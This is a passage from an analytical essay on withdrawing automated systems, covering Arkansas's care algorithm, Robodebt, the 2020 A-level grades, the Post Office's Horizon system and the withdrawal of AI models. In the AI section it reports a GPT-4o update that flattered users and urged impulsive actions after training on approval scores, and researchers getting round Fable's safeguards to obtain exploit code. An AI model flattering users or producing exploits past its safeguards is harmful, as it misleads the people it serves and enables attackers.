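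Legislators were divided. Two committees recommended against readopting the algorithm in September 2018, but another panel backed it later that month, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette headline *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. The legislature eventually told the department to get rid of the algorithm, and the department planned to have a new system ready by January 2019. Johnson and colleagues describe officials scrambling to develop a replacement and train human assessors. Since the federal agency had ruled out professional discretion, the nurses presumably never got back all the freedom they had before 2016. Arkansas is therefore a doubtful case of reversal, and perhaps closer to one of replacement.

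The new system led to another lawsuit. In 2019 the department removed one person from the programme and cut two other people's care by about 30%, although their health hadn't improved. All three had been receiving 30 to 33 hours of care a week, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022). They appealed at once, which should have kept their care in place until a decision, but the department cut it anyway. Legal Aid had warned officials about this failure at least 18 times since 2016.

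The state settled that case in 2023 for $460,000, including legal fees, and agreed to retrain staff and fix its appeals procedure (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023)). The money compensated three people for what happened under the first algorithm's replacement. Johnson and colleagues mistakenly treat it as compensation for the first algorithm's cuts, and note that hundreds of others got nothing.

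Arkansas could have avoided some of this when it introduced the algorithm. In IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor whose work the system was based on, recommends letting people already on a programme keep their old terms, or at least changing their care gradually. The state would have saved less money at first but had far fewer cuts to undo.

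### How Robodebt invented debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's government used to recover overpaid benefits. It began as a pilot in April 2015 and continued until November 2019. Benefit recipients had to report their income every fortnight, because their entitlement for each fortnight depended on what they earned in it. The tax office held income figures covering longer periods, often a whole year. The system spread each figure evenly across the fortnights in its period and compared the result with what the person had reported.

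Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights, she claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight and correctly reports no income. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The system averages her yearly income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight.

The system therefore treats her as having earned an unreported A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work. On that income her benefit would have been only A$50 a fortnight, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. She owes nothing, and both the annual total and everything she reported were correct.

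Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people claim benefits because their income varies. According to Austaxpolicy, students were especially likely to be affected because the academic year and the tax year don't match. The government also made the people it accused prove that they didn't owe the money, which meant finding payslips that might be several years old.

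The Robodebt scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that later investigated it. Ministers kept the scheme going for almost three more years. A legal aid organisation took the government to court, and a class action followed in 2019. In November that year, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

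Dropping averaging was easy for new cases because officials could already calculate debts from payslips, bank statements and other evidence, as they had for about 202,000 of the people in the class action. No one's benefit payments depended on averaging, but the government relied on it for budget savings, which may help explain why it took so long to give it up.

The usual ways of catching such a mistake had failed. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reports that the royal commission criticised the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal that heard people's appeals for doing nothing effective to stop the scheme. People could challenge their own debts, but, as in Arkansas, a challenge could succeed without changing how the government treated everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the tribunal's first-level decisions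 on benefits when they raise significant points of law, which would make a ruling in one person's favour harder to ignore. It also recommended that departments tell people when they automate decisions and let independent experts inspect the rules.

### What Robodebt cost

Undoing the old debts has been far harder than changing the method. The Federal Court of Australia found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and paid another A$112 million to settle the class action.

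That settlement didn't last. In 2021 the judge had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission then found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and the class action's lawyers appealed for more compensation. The government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million (InDaily, *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement*, 2025), and the court approved the deal on 23 June 2026.

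| Part of the bill | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Debts cancelled, including about 751 already collected and refunded | 1,763 |
| First class action settlement | 112 |
| Second settlement: compensation | 475 |
| Second settlement: legal costs | 13.5 |
| Second settlement: running the payment scheme | up to 60 |
| Total | about 2,424 |

SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* says that Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, apparently based on this total. But about A$1 billion of the total is money that the government demanded and never received. The A$751 million in refunds wasn't a loss in the ordinary sense either, since the government had no right to the money.

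The royal commission's more useful estimate put the cost of setting up, running and winding back the scheme at A$971 million and the savings at A$406 million, according to figures the prime minister read out in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The net cost was therefore A$565 million. The estimate dates from 2023, so unless it allowed for further compensation, the second settlement raises the net cost to about A$1.1 billion. The scheme was meant to save money, and these figures don't include the harm to the people it accused.

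The government could have stopped the scheme at the end of 2016, when it would have had far fewer debts to cancel and people to compensate. Each further month of operation increased *R* in the earlier formula, while the money coming in made *a* look higher than it was. Officials who looked only at the collections would have thought the scheme was working.

About 125,000 people registered for the second settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, those who chose a fixed sum should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments based on individual assessments won't start until mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Some harm can't be repaired, as with Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, who each lost a son to suicide after he had received a debt notice. Both women gave evidence to the royal commission.

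### Why England could withdraw its grades in four days

In 2020 the pandemic led the British government to cancel A-levels, the exams that most 18-year-olds in England take to get into university. Teachers estimated the grade each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, worried that the estimates would be too generous, so it adjusted them with an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past results. A strong student could lose a grade because earlier students at the same school had done poorly.

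Students received their results on 13 August, and the algorithm had lowered nearly 40% of the grades their teachers had estimated. Students protested in the streets, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual agreed to give each student the teacher's estimate or the algorithm's grade, whichever was higher. Johnson and colleagues note that British exam boards did the same for students in other countries.

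The protests explain why ministers wanted to change course. Hundreds of thousands of students had received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions, whereas the people who lost care in Arkansas were scattered across the state and often unable to leave home. But ministers could act within days only because schools had already submitted a grade for every student. If teachers had supplied only rankings, ministers would have had to wait for new assessments or a later round of exams, however large the protests were.

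Using teachers' grades instead caused other problems. They were well above those of earlier years, as Ofqual had feared, which gave students in 2020 an advantage over applicants with ordinary exam results. The reversal took only four days but couldn't undo all the effects of the first set of grades, because universities had already begun to fill their courses based on them. Some universities asked students who now qualified to wait a year.

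### What a cancelled system leaves behind

The A-level grades and Robodebt are unusual because the authorities changed past decisions. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned a system after using it didn't change the decisions already made with it, and that few owners paid compensation. As far as the researchers could tell, Oregon didn't reopen child welfare investigations that it had closed with the help of its tool, and employers didn't look again at job applications that an algorithm had rejected.

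Reviewing old decisions is easiest when the records already contain a better answer, as they did for the A-levels. Otherwise, the review can cost more than the decisions are worth. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes an unlawful way of calculating Australian benefit debts that was separate from Robodebt and much older. It affected almost three million people and A$4.31 billion of debt. Officials were supposed to recalculate all of this debt using a court-approved method. According to the government, the median debt was A$330 and people had owed the money for an average of 19 years. Reports suggested that the government might waive debts instead, which could well be cheaper than working out what each person owed.

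A cancelled system can also continue to affect how an organisation works. Upol Ehsan and colleagues (2022) call this the algorithmic imprint. They developed the idea by studying the grading affair in Bangladesh, where some schools also enter students for British exams. The imprint includes the data an organisation has learned to collect, the procedures it built around the algorithm and the expectations people formed while it was running. For example, an agency that abandons a risk score may keep asking families the questions used to calculate it, because they are still on the form and staff are used to having the answers. The imprint is harder to measure than a refund, and some of it may be useful.

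The product may also survive after an agency drops it. In 2020, Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would happen. Palo Alto also dropped it. Public records showed that PredPol's maker had contracts, many of them previously undisclosed, with dozens of other American cities. The company later renamed itself Geolitica and changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, bought some of Geolitica's technology in 2023 and continued to maintain versions of the prediction software.

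This may be innocent, because a program that works badly for one police force might suit another. But the next buyer may not know why the last one stopped using it, particularly if the seller has changed its name and no public register lists cancelled systems. Redden and colleagues recommend that any public body planning an automated decision system first look at how similar ones have failed elsewhere and explain publicly what it will do differently.

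## The Post Office's Horizon system, which stayed in use

Legal challenges ended the Arkansas algorithm and Robodebt's income averaging within a few years. The Post Office, the state-owned company that runs Britain's post office network, lost just as clearly in court but kept its system. In 2019 a High Court judge accepted the main arguments of about 555 people who had challenged Horizon, the software that keeps every branch's accounts. Branches are still using Horizon at the end of 2026.

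### How false shortfalls led to convictions

Postmasters, who run post office branches under contract, enter every sale, deposit and withdrawal in Horizon. The software works out how much cash and stock the branch should hold, and the postmaster compares that with what the branch actually holds. If a bug makes Horizon record a £5,000 delivery of banknotes twice, the branch will appear to be £5,000 short, though nobody has taken anything.

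The Post Office made postmasters pay for shortfalls. Between 2000 and 2013 it also prosecuted some of them in England and Wales for theft, fraud or false accounting, using Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in the first volume of its report (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025) that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people. He also concluded that the Post Office had wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses that never happened.

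By October 2026 victims had received more than £1.7 billion and 87% of claims had been settled, according to *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026). The final bill is uncertain. The National Audit Office couldn't get enough evidence to confirm the amount ministers had set aside in 2024–25 for one of the compensation schemes. In June 2026 Parliament's business and trade committee urged Fujitsu, which supplies Horizon, to make an interim payment immediately, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

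### Every sale goes through Horizon

The Post Office said in a tender notice that it relies on Horizon "to process all its transactions with customers". These transactions cover parcels, retail sales, financial services, government services and banking, in more than 11,500 branches. Customers of over 30 banks and building societies can use their accounts there.

According to Computer Weekly, postmasters submitted their accounts by hand before Horizon, some with the help of a simple program called Capture. A branch could still sell stamps that way, but a postmaster with a paper ledger can't check a customer's bank balance before handing over £200. For much of the Post Office's present business, then, *h*, the yearly value of the old method, is close to zero, and even a bad computer system is worth more. The Post Office could realistically only replace Horizon with other software, which isn't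 a reversal as defined here.

Going back was easiest during the roll-out, which began in about September 1999 and took more than two years. Branches still waiting for Horizon were using the old methods, so the Post Office would have had a working fallback if it had stopped to investigate then. Postmasters who had received Horizon began complaining almost at once, and some Fujitsu employees had known even earlier that it could produce false figures. Johnson and colleagues found that owners struggle to abandon systems that much else depends on, which fits Horizon after 2002 very well.

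### Fujitsu's code

The Post Office also depended on one company, Fujitsu, to keep Horizon running. Fujitsu had written the software, and its staff knew how the parts fitted together. The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (March 2025) describes Horizon as five systems in one, written in outdated versions of programming languages. It calls the design "monolithic", meaning the parts are so closely connected that engineers can't easily replace one without changing the others.

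The Post Office didn't fully own the software either. It didn't arrange a process for getting access to specified Fujitsu intellectual property and help with a handover to new suppliers until it extended the contract in 2021, 22 years after signing it (Post Office notice). In 2023 it bought some of the rights for £10 million. Jason Coyne, one of the first experts to identify Horizon's flaws, told the BBC it was "utter madness" to rely on a system the Post Office didn't fully own (Asian Trader).

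### Why admitting the fault took so long

Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could make errors. But until Fujitsu replaced that version in 2010, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". That year it commissioned an internal review of the complaints. The reviewer simply asked the IT team and Fujitsu's staff, who assured him the software was reliable, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report*. In 2015 the Post Office was still telling MPs and journalists that Horizon had no bugs, though campaigners had found one that caused shortfalls at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland (Computer Weekly).

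Henry Staunton, a former chairman, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that when he arrived, he had the impression that people in the business "didn't fully accept" the 2019 judgment.

The Post Office could have prevented most of the harm without removing Horizon. The software put wrong numbers into the accounts, but people at the Post Office decided to treat those numbers as proof. They could have kept the tills running and investigated each shortfall before demanding money or going to court. This would have partly reversed the automation, because people would again have decided whether money was missing. It was technically possible, since the Post Office ended its own prosecutions in England and Wales in 2013 and branches kept trading.

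But investigating shortfalls properly would have meant accepting that Horizon could be wrong. That would have cast doubt on every earlier conviction and very probably prompted new claims for compensation. A manager in 2010 who thought only of the Post Office's finances had a strong reason to keep quiet, and each new prosecution made it stronger.

Denial doesn't fully explain why Horizon stayed in use, though, because the Post Office began looking for new suppliers in 2012, while it was still insisting that the system worked. A company can want a cheaper or more modern system without admitting that the old one is faulty. Denial mainly made the search less urgent. According to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*, the Post Office recognised that Horizon had to be replaced at the end of the court case.

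### Three failed attempts and a fourth

One early plan was to divide Fujitsu's work among several suppliers, including IBM, Atos and Accenture, and introduce a new system for the counters. The Post Office abandoned the plan and paid IBM millions of pounds for work on the project, according to an insider quoted by Computer Weekly.

The Post Office then tried to keep the software but move it from Fujitsu's data centres to a cloud provider. When it extended the contract in 2021, it expected to stop using the data centres by March 2023. But the project ran into technical problems that the Post Office couldn't solve at a reasonable cost, and it announced its decision to "pivot back" to Fujitsu in *Extension of the Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services*. This attempt did have a fallback, which was the arrangement the Post Office was trying to leave.

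Meanwhile, the Post Office was building its own replacement for Horizon, New Branch IT (NBIT). Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation* reports that it had planned to finish by March 2024 for about £200 million. In 2024 government project reviewers gave NBIT their worst rating and called it "currently unachievable". Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued* reports that by then the budget had risen from £180 million to £1.1 billion and the project faced a delay of up to five years. Board minutes record that Chris Brocklesby, who ran the Post Office's transformation, replied that the reviewers "were not system building experts". He later told the inquiry that the Post Office could stop using Horizon at the end of 2028 if everything went to plan.

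When the Post Office halted development of NBIT in November 2024, the system was too slow and could process only domestic mail, and new screens and printers sat unused in a warehouse (Computing's *Post Office halts development of Horizon replacement, facing backlash*). *Asian Trader* puts the cost at up to £2 billion. Like the £1.1 billion, this must be an estimate for the whole programme, not money already spent.

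The fourth attempt relies on outside suppliers. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* describes two contracts worth £492 million in total. The headline figure of £410 million is presumably the same sum before VAT. The larger contract, worth up to £322.8 million, is for running Horizon and managing the change, and the other, worth £169.2 million, is for a ready-made till system.

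Accenture signed the first contract in mid-2026. The Post Office put off signing the second contract three times, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026), before reaching agreement with OneView Commerce that summer.

Under this plan, Accenture will first take over the old system from Fujitsu, and the new tills will then arrive in phases. That seems more realistic than replacing the supplier and the software together, but it means Horizon will stay in use after Fujitsu leaves. The Post Office was still working out a timetable when it signed the last contracts, according to its *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*. Accenture's contract could run until June 2033.

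### The price of staying another year

For now Fujitsu continues to support Horizon. The Post Office has published the cost of its three latest contract extensions.

| Agreed | Period covered | Cost | Post Office's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | April 2024 to March 2025, data centres and networks only | £36 million | Failed move to the cloud |
| November 2024 | April 2025 to March 2026 | £63 million | Delays to NBIT |
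| November 2025 | April 2026 to March 2027 | £41 million | New supplier not yet in place |
| Total | | £140 million | |

In a November 2025 notice, the Post Office warned that it might need Fujitsu for another 6 to 12 months after March 2027. It put the total value of the contract at £2.479 billion, up from £846.7 million originally.

*Asian Trader* reports that the Post Office has spent more than £600 million on extensions and stopgap contracts since the search for new suppliers began in 2012. That is more than the £492 million planned for the replacement. The comparison makes the replacement look like better value than it is, because the £600 million also kept the branches running, which the Post Office would have had to pay for anyway. Even so, the series of short extensions has cost as much as a major project without providing a new system.

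Each extension was hard to refuse because no other supplier could have been ready within a year. Procurement law did little to prevent repeated extensions. The Post Office used a rule that lets public bodies extend a contract without competition when changing supplier isn't practical and the extra cost is no more than half the original value. The limit applies to each extension separately. The latest extension added only 4.8% of the original value, although the contract's total value had nearly tripled.

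The Post Office's account of the technical difficulties should also be read with some caution, because it had to show such difficulties to use the rule. It wrote in November 2025 that it couldn't "simply hand this system over to another supplier", when it was already looking for a supplier to take the system over. These are consistent if a handover is possible but takes more than a year to prepare. The notices also list the expense of running two systems at once among the "sunk costs" of changing supplier. But the Post Office hasn't spent this money yet, so the expense should count in the decision.

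### What a better contract or design could have changed

Horizon stayed in use for three separate reasons. The branches couldn't work without it. The Post Office depended on its contract with Fujitsu, the only company in a position to run the system. The Post Office also didn't want to admit that Horizon was faulty.

The Post Office could have avoided most of its contractual dependence if its 1999 contract had included rights to the code, up-to-date documentation and a duty to train a successor. The rights needn't have been expensive, since the £10 million it paid for them in 2023 was about the cost of two months of the 2025–26 extension. Coyne called the price cheap "because who else would buy it?" But owning code is of limited use without people who understand it, so Accenture has to take over "knowledge, ways of working and key people" from Fujitsu, according to the Post Office's *Horizon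 Replacement Programme*.

The Post Office may be becoming similarly dependent on Accenture. In February 2026 it gave the company a further £54 million contract for back-office systems without competition, on the grounds that no other supplier could do the work (The Stack's *Accenture wins competition-free £54m from Post Office*).

Better design could have reduced the technical dependence, but not ended it. In 1996 the Post Office chose between a custom-built system and GlobalSTORE, a standard retail package. A member of the team that favoured the package told Computer Weekly that choosing the custom system was "akin to gambling", though he had lost that argument, so he isn't neutral. GlobalSTORE came from ICL, whose subsidiary built Horizon, so choosing it might have left the Post Office with the same supplier, though probably with software that was easier to upgrade.

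A system made of separate parts would have helped more, because the Post Office could have replaced the mail software first and left banking until later. A version of NBIT that handled only domestic mail might then have been of some use. Engineers can now use AI to rewrite old programs much faster, which may make even a badly designed system easier to replace. But with any design, the branches would still have needed a computer system to serve bank customers.

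Neither a better contract nor a better design would have made the Post Office admit that Horizon was wrong. People at both the Post Office and Fujitsu already knew about the errors. The contract required Fujitsu to support prosecutions, a duty the Post Office removed only in the extension agreed in November 2024. A clause requiring Fujitsu to send every postmaster a list of known bugs would have helped the accused defend themselves, but the Post Office would have had to ask for it. Postmasters had to prove the errors in court, almost 20 years after the first complaints.

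## AI models withdrawn from their users

The Post Office began looking for new suppliers in 2012, and its branches still run on Horizon. AI companies replace the software behind their products every few months, and some have withdrawn a model within a day. A model is the trained program that produces a chatbot's answers. It is a very large file of numbers that the company usually keeps on its own computers, and customers use it over the internet.

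If another model takes over the work, withdrawing the old one is a repair or a replacement, not a reversal.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

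By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version first and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

Going back was simple because OpenAI hosts the model. The company's computers pass each ChatGPT message to whichever version OpenAI has chosen. OpenAI still had the earlier version, so it only had to send messages there instead. Users had nothing to install or relearn. OpenAI spent most of the 24 hours keeping the service stable and avoiding new faults. Going back therefore took little more than a few days of engineers' time, and OpenAI knew how well the old version worked because it had been in service the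 week before.

The fault began in training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them in several ways and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. For this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new score weakened the effect of the one that had been limiting flattery. Several other changes may have contributed, though each had looked like an improvement by itself.

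OpenAI's checks before launch didn't stop the update. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured flattery. Its safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial had gone well.

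The trial was a poor check for this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new training score. A model that has learned to please people will do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over problems like this even when its metrics are good.

Restoring the old version did not undo the advice ChatGPT had already given. OpenAI acknowledged that it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. The restoration on Tuesday did not help anyone who had left a job or broken with a relative that weekend with ChatGPT's encouragement. Nobody knows how many there were. The company hadn't announced the update in advance, so users had no particular reason to be wary.

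### The model people wanted back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Many users objected to losing GPT-4o. They complained that GPT-5 was colder, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and they had it within days. He conceded that the company had underestimated how much people valued it. OpenAI could restore the model quickly because it was still running it for software developers, who paid to use it in their own products.

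OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. With some 800 million users, that would be about 800,000 people. The percentage understates how common attachment to GPT-4o was, because people on the free version could no longer select it.

Research on this attachment is limited. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o and found two main reasons for resistance. Some people had built their work around the model, while others thought of it as a companion. Lai also found that losing the choice of model helped turn private complaints into collective protest. Because the posts came from a protest, they can show why people objected but not what share of users felt the same way.

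The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had earlier run a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers assigned each person a kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to use it. Lonely people may have used it more, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone dependent.

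For these users, GPT-5 wasn't a substitute for GPT-4o, however well it did on tests. A programmer who loses a model can judge the next one by whether the code it writes runs, but someone who has confided in GPT-4o for a year may want only that model.

### The June 2026 export order

OpenAI made both of those decisions itself, but in June 2026 the American government forced a company to withdraw its models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, describes the arrangements since then as a de facto licensing system, in which companies need approval in practice though no law requires it. The government describes its framework as voluntary and had not published it by October.

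Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which used it to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

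Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon contacted officials on Thursday night and that at least five other companies also called the administration. A government order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order under its export control powers, and that Anthropic disabled Fable and Mythos late that night.

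The order covered only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore cut off everyone. If it had been able to verify nationality, most American customers could presumably have kept the models.

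Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. The company later reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also said that government researchers had tested the safeguards before and after it improved them, and found them extraordinarily strong. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* criticises the secrecy of the process but accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

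The models came back in stages. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, a little under three weeks after it was withdrawn.

Fable came back with a new filter that blocks more than 99% of uses of the technique Amazon found. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and quicker warnings about security problems. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances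 change.

The order also affected OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June. Officials reportedly approved a wider launch in early July. Forrester's *Total Recall* says that "generally available" is now conditional.

### What customers did meanwhile

Most customers could go back to an older model. GitHub, whose Copilot tool helps programmers write code, suspended Fable on 12 June but kept Opus 4.8 and two smaller Claude models (GitHub, 2026). Fable had been available for three days, so few companies had built anything important on it.

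Security teams lost more. Some had been using Mythos to look for flaws and test their defences, and the order cut this work short, according to one adviser in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the government that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

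The most detailed usage figures come from *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026), an analysis on a personal website. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. The figures measure traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The last column shows GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released during the ban.

| Week in 2026 | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) | GLM-5.2's share |
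|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June, before Fable | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% |
| 9–15 June, Fable released and withdrawn | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% |
| 16–22 June | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% |

Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5% from its peak, and in the last week of June it was still about a fifth higher than before Fable came out. Most of the company's customers on OpenRouter evidently stayed and used its other models. The analysis emphasises Anthropic's falling share instead, and concludes that GLM took most of the share it lost.

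Some developers did try GLM-5.2, though the ban may not have been the reason. The model was new, and its price per token was a tenth of Fable's. Google and DeepSeek also lost share in those weeks, although nobody had withdrawn their models. Some of GLM-5.2's users had moved from its predecessor, which handled 1% to 2% of OpenRouter's traffic before the ban and about half that afterwards.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* estimates, using spending data from Ramp's customers, that 43.5% of American businesses were paying for Anthropic's models in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. In late July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, a cheaper alternative to Fable that soon overtook it in business spending, which suggests that many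 customers didn't need the most powerful model.

There is no good evidence on whether anyone went back to doing the work without AI. OpenRouter's total traffic rose after the order and then held steady, so its users did not give up AI in large numbers. But the service covers only part of the market, and growth in other use could hide a few thousand people who stopped using AI for two weeks, such as security analysts who read code by hand instead.

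Most of the advice that followed was about finding other models. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* told companies to stop relying on a single model, pay for backups and be ready to switch immediately. Abroad, the order strengthened the case for home-grown AI. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had "never really felt" it. Both responses protect customers from losing one supplier but don't reduce their reliance on AI.

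### A model nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable because every copy in use ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. The maker of an open-weight model lacks that control because it publishes the model's weights, the file of numbers that anyone can download to run the model on their own machines.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way in mid-June 2026, within days of the order against Anthropic. Its licence lets people use, copy and modify the model freely. The company used the timing to promote the model. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes the company's statement that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

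If someone found a dangerous fault in GLM-5.2, Z.ai could take down its official download, stop running the model on its own service, publish a corrected version and warn people about the old one. It couldn't delete or alter the copies that others already have. Anyone running a downloaded model can decline the corrected version or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. By contrast, when Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards, Anthropic added a filter that applied to every user on the day the model returned.

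Recall can still have some effect in practice. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of running their own copy. Z.ai can ask those companies to switch to a corrected version, and a government can order the ones in its territory to do so. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control once they publish the weights. These measures would reduce casual use but do little about a determined group with its own computers, or a host in a country that refuses to cooperate.

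Once a maker publishes a model's weights, it can therefore no longer withdraw the model. OpenAI discovered the flattery in GPT-4o only after launch, when large numbers of people were using it. A company that hosts a model for several months before publishing its weights can find such faults while it can still correct them for everyone. Customers may see the permanence as an advantage, since a company that has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep using it whatever officials in Washington or Beijing decide.

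A government also gains less by withdrawing a hosted model if open-weight models can do the same thing. Kimi K2.7 was one of the eight models that reproduced Fable's demonstration in Anthropic's tests. It was made by Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order kept Fable from foreigners for almost three weeks without removing the ability that had worried officials.

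### Changing models and giving up AI

Users still had AI in all of these cases. Replacing one model with another is easy because the people, the equipment and the way of working all stay the same. A developer may only need to change the name of the model in a program, then check that the instructions still produce good results. Similarly, a shop that switches brands of self-checkout machine doesn't need to hire cashiers, so we would learn nothing from the switch about how hard cashiers are to find.

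Losing one AI model is much less damaging than losing AI altogether. Suppose 10 programmers using AI now produce what 30 used to produce without it. If they have to switch to a model that makes them 5% less productive, the firm loses the work of one and a half of the original 30. If they lose AI altogether, it loses the work of 20, and recruiting that many people would take months, if they could be found. The firm could pass every test of switching between models and still be unable to cope with losing them all.

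Switching also works only while other models are available. In the last days of June 2026, Fable was unavailable and OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6, both because of the government. The newest models from two leading American companies were therefore off the general market, though both companies' older models kept running. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, but even then customers would keep the models they already had.

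Losing every major model at once would be much more disruptive than the June order, when most of the affected customers had been using Fable for three days. A security flaw common to all the models could cause such a loss, as could a law that covered old models as well as new ones. The backups Gartner recommends would also fail, except for any copies that companies had downloaded and were still allowed to use. A company could get some idea of how it would cope by switching off AI in one office for a month and comparing that office's work with the work of offices that still had it.

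## Skills after the automation is taken away

For seven years, a Finnish accounting firm used a program to calculate how clients' buildings, machines and vehicles lost value and to fill in the tax forms. When the firm's managers dropped the program in 2015, the accountants found that they could no longer do the work themselves.

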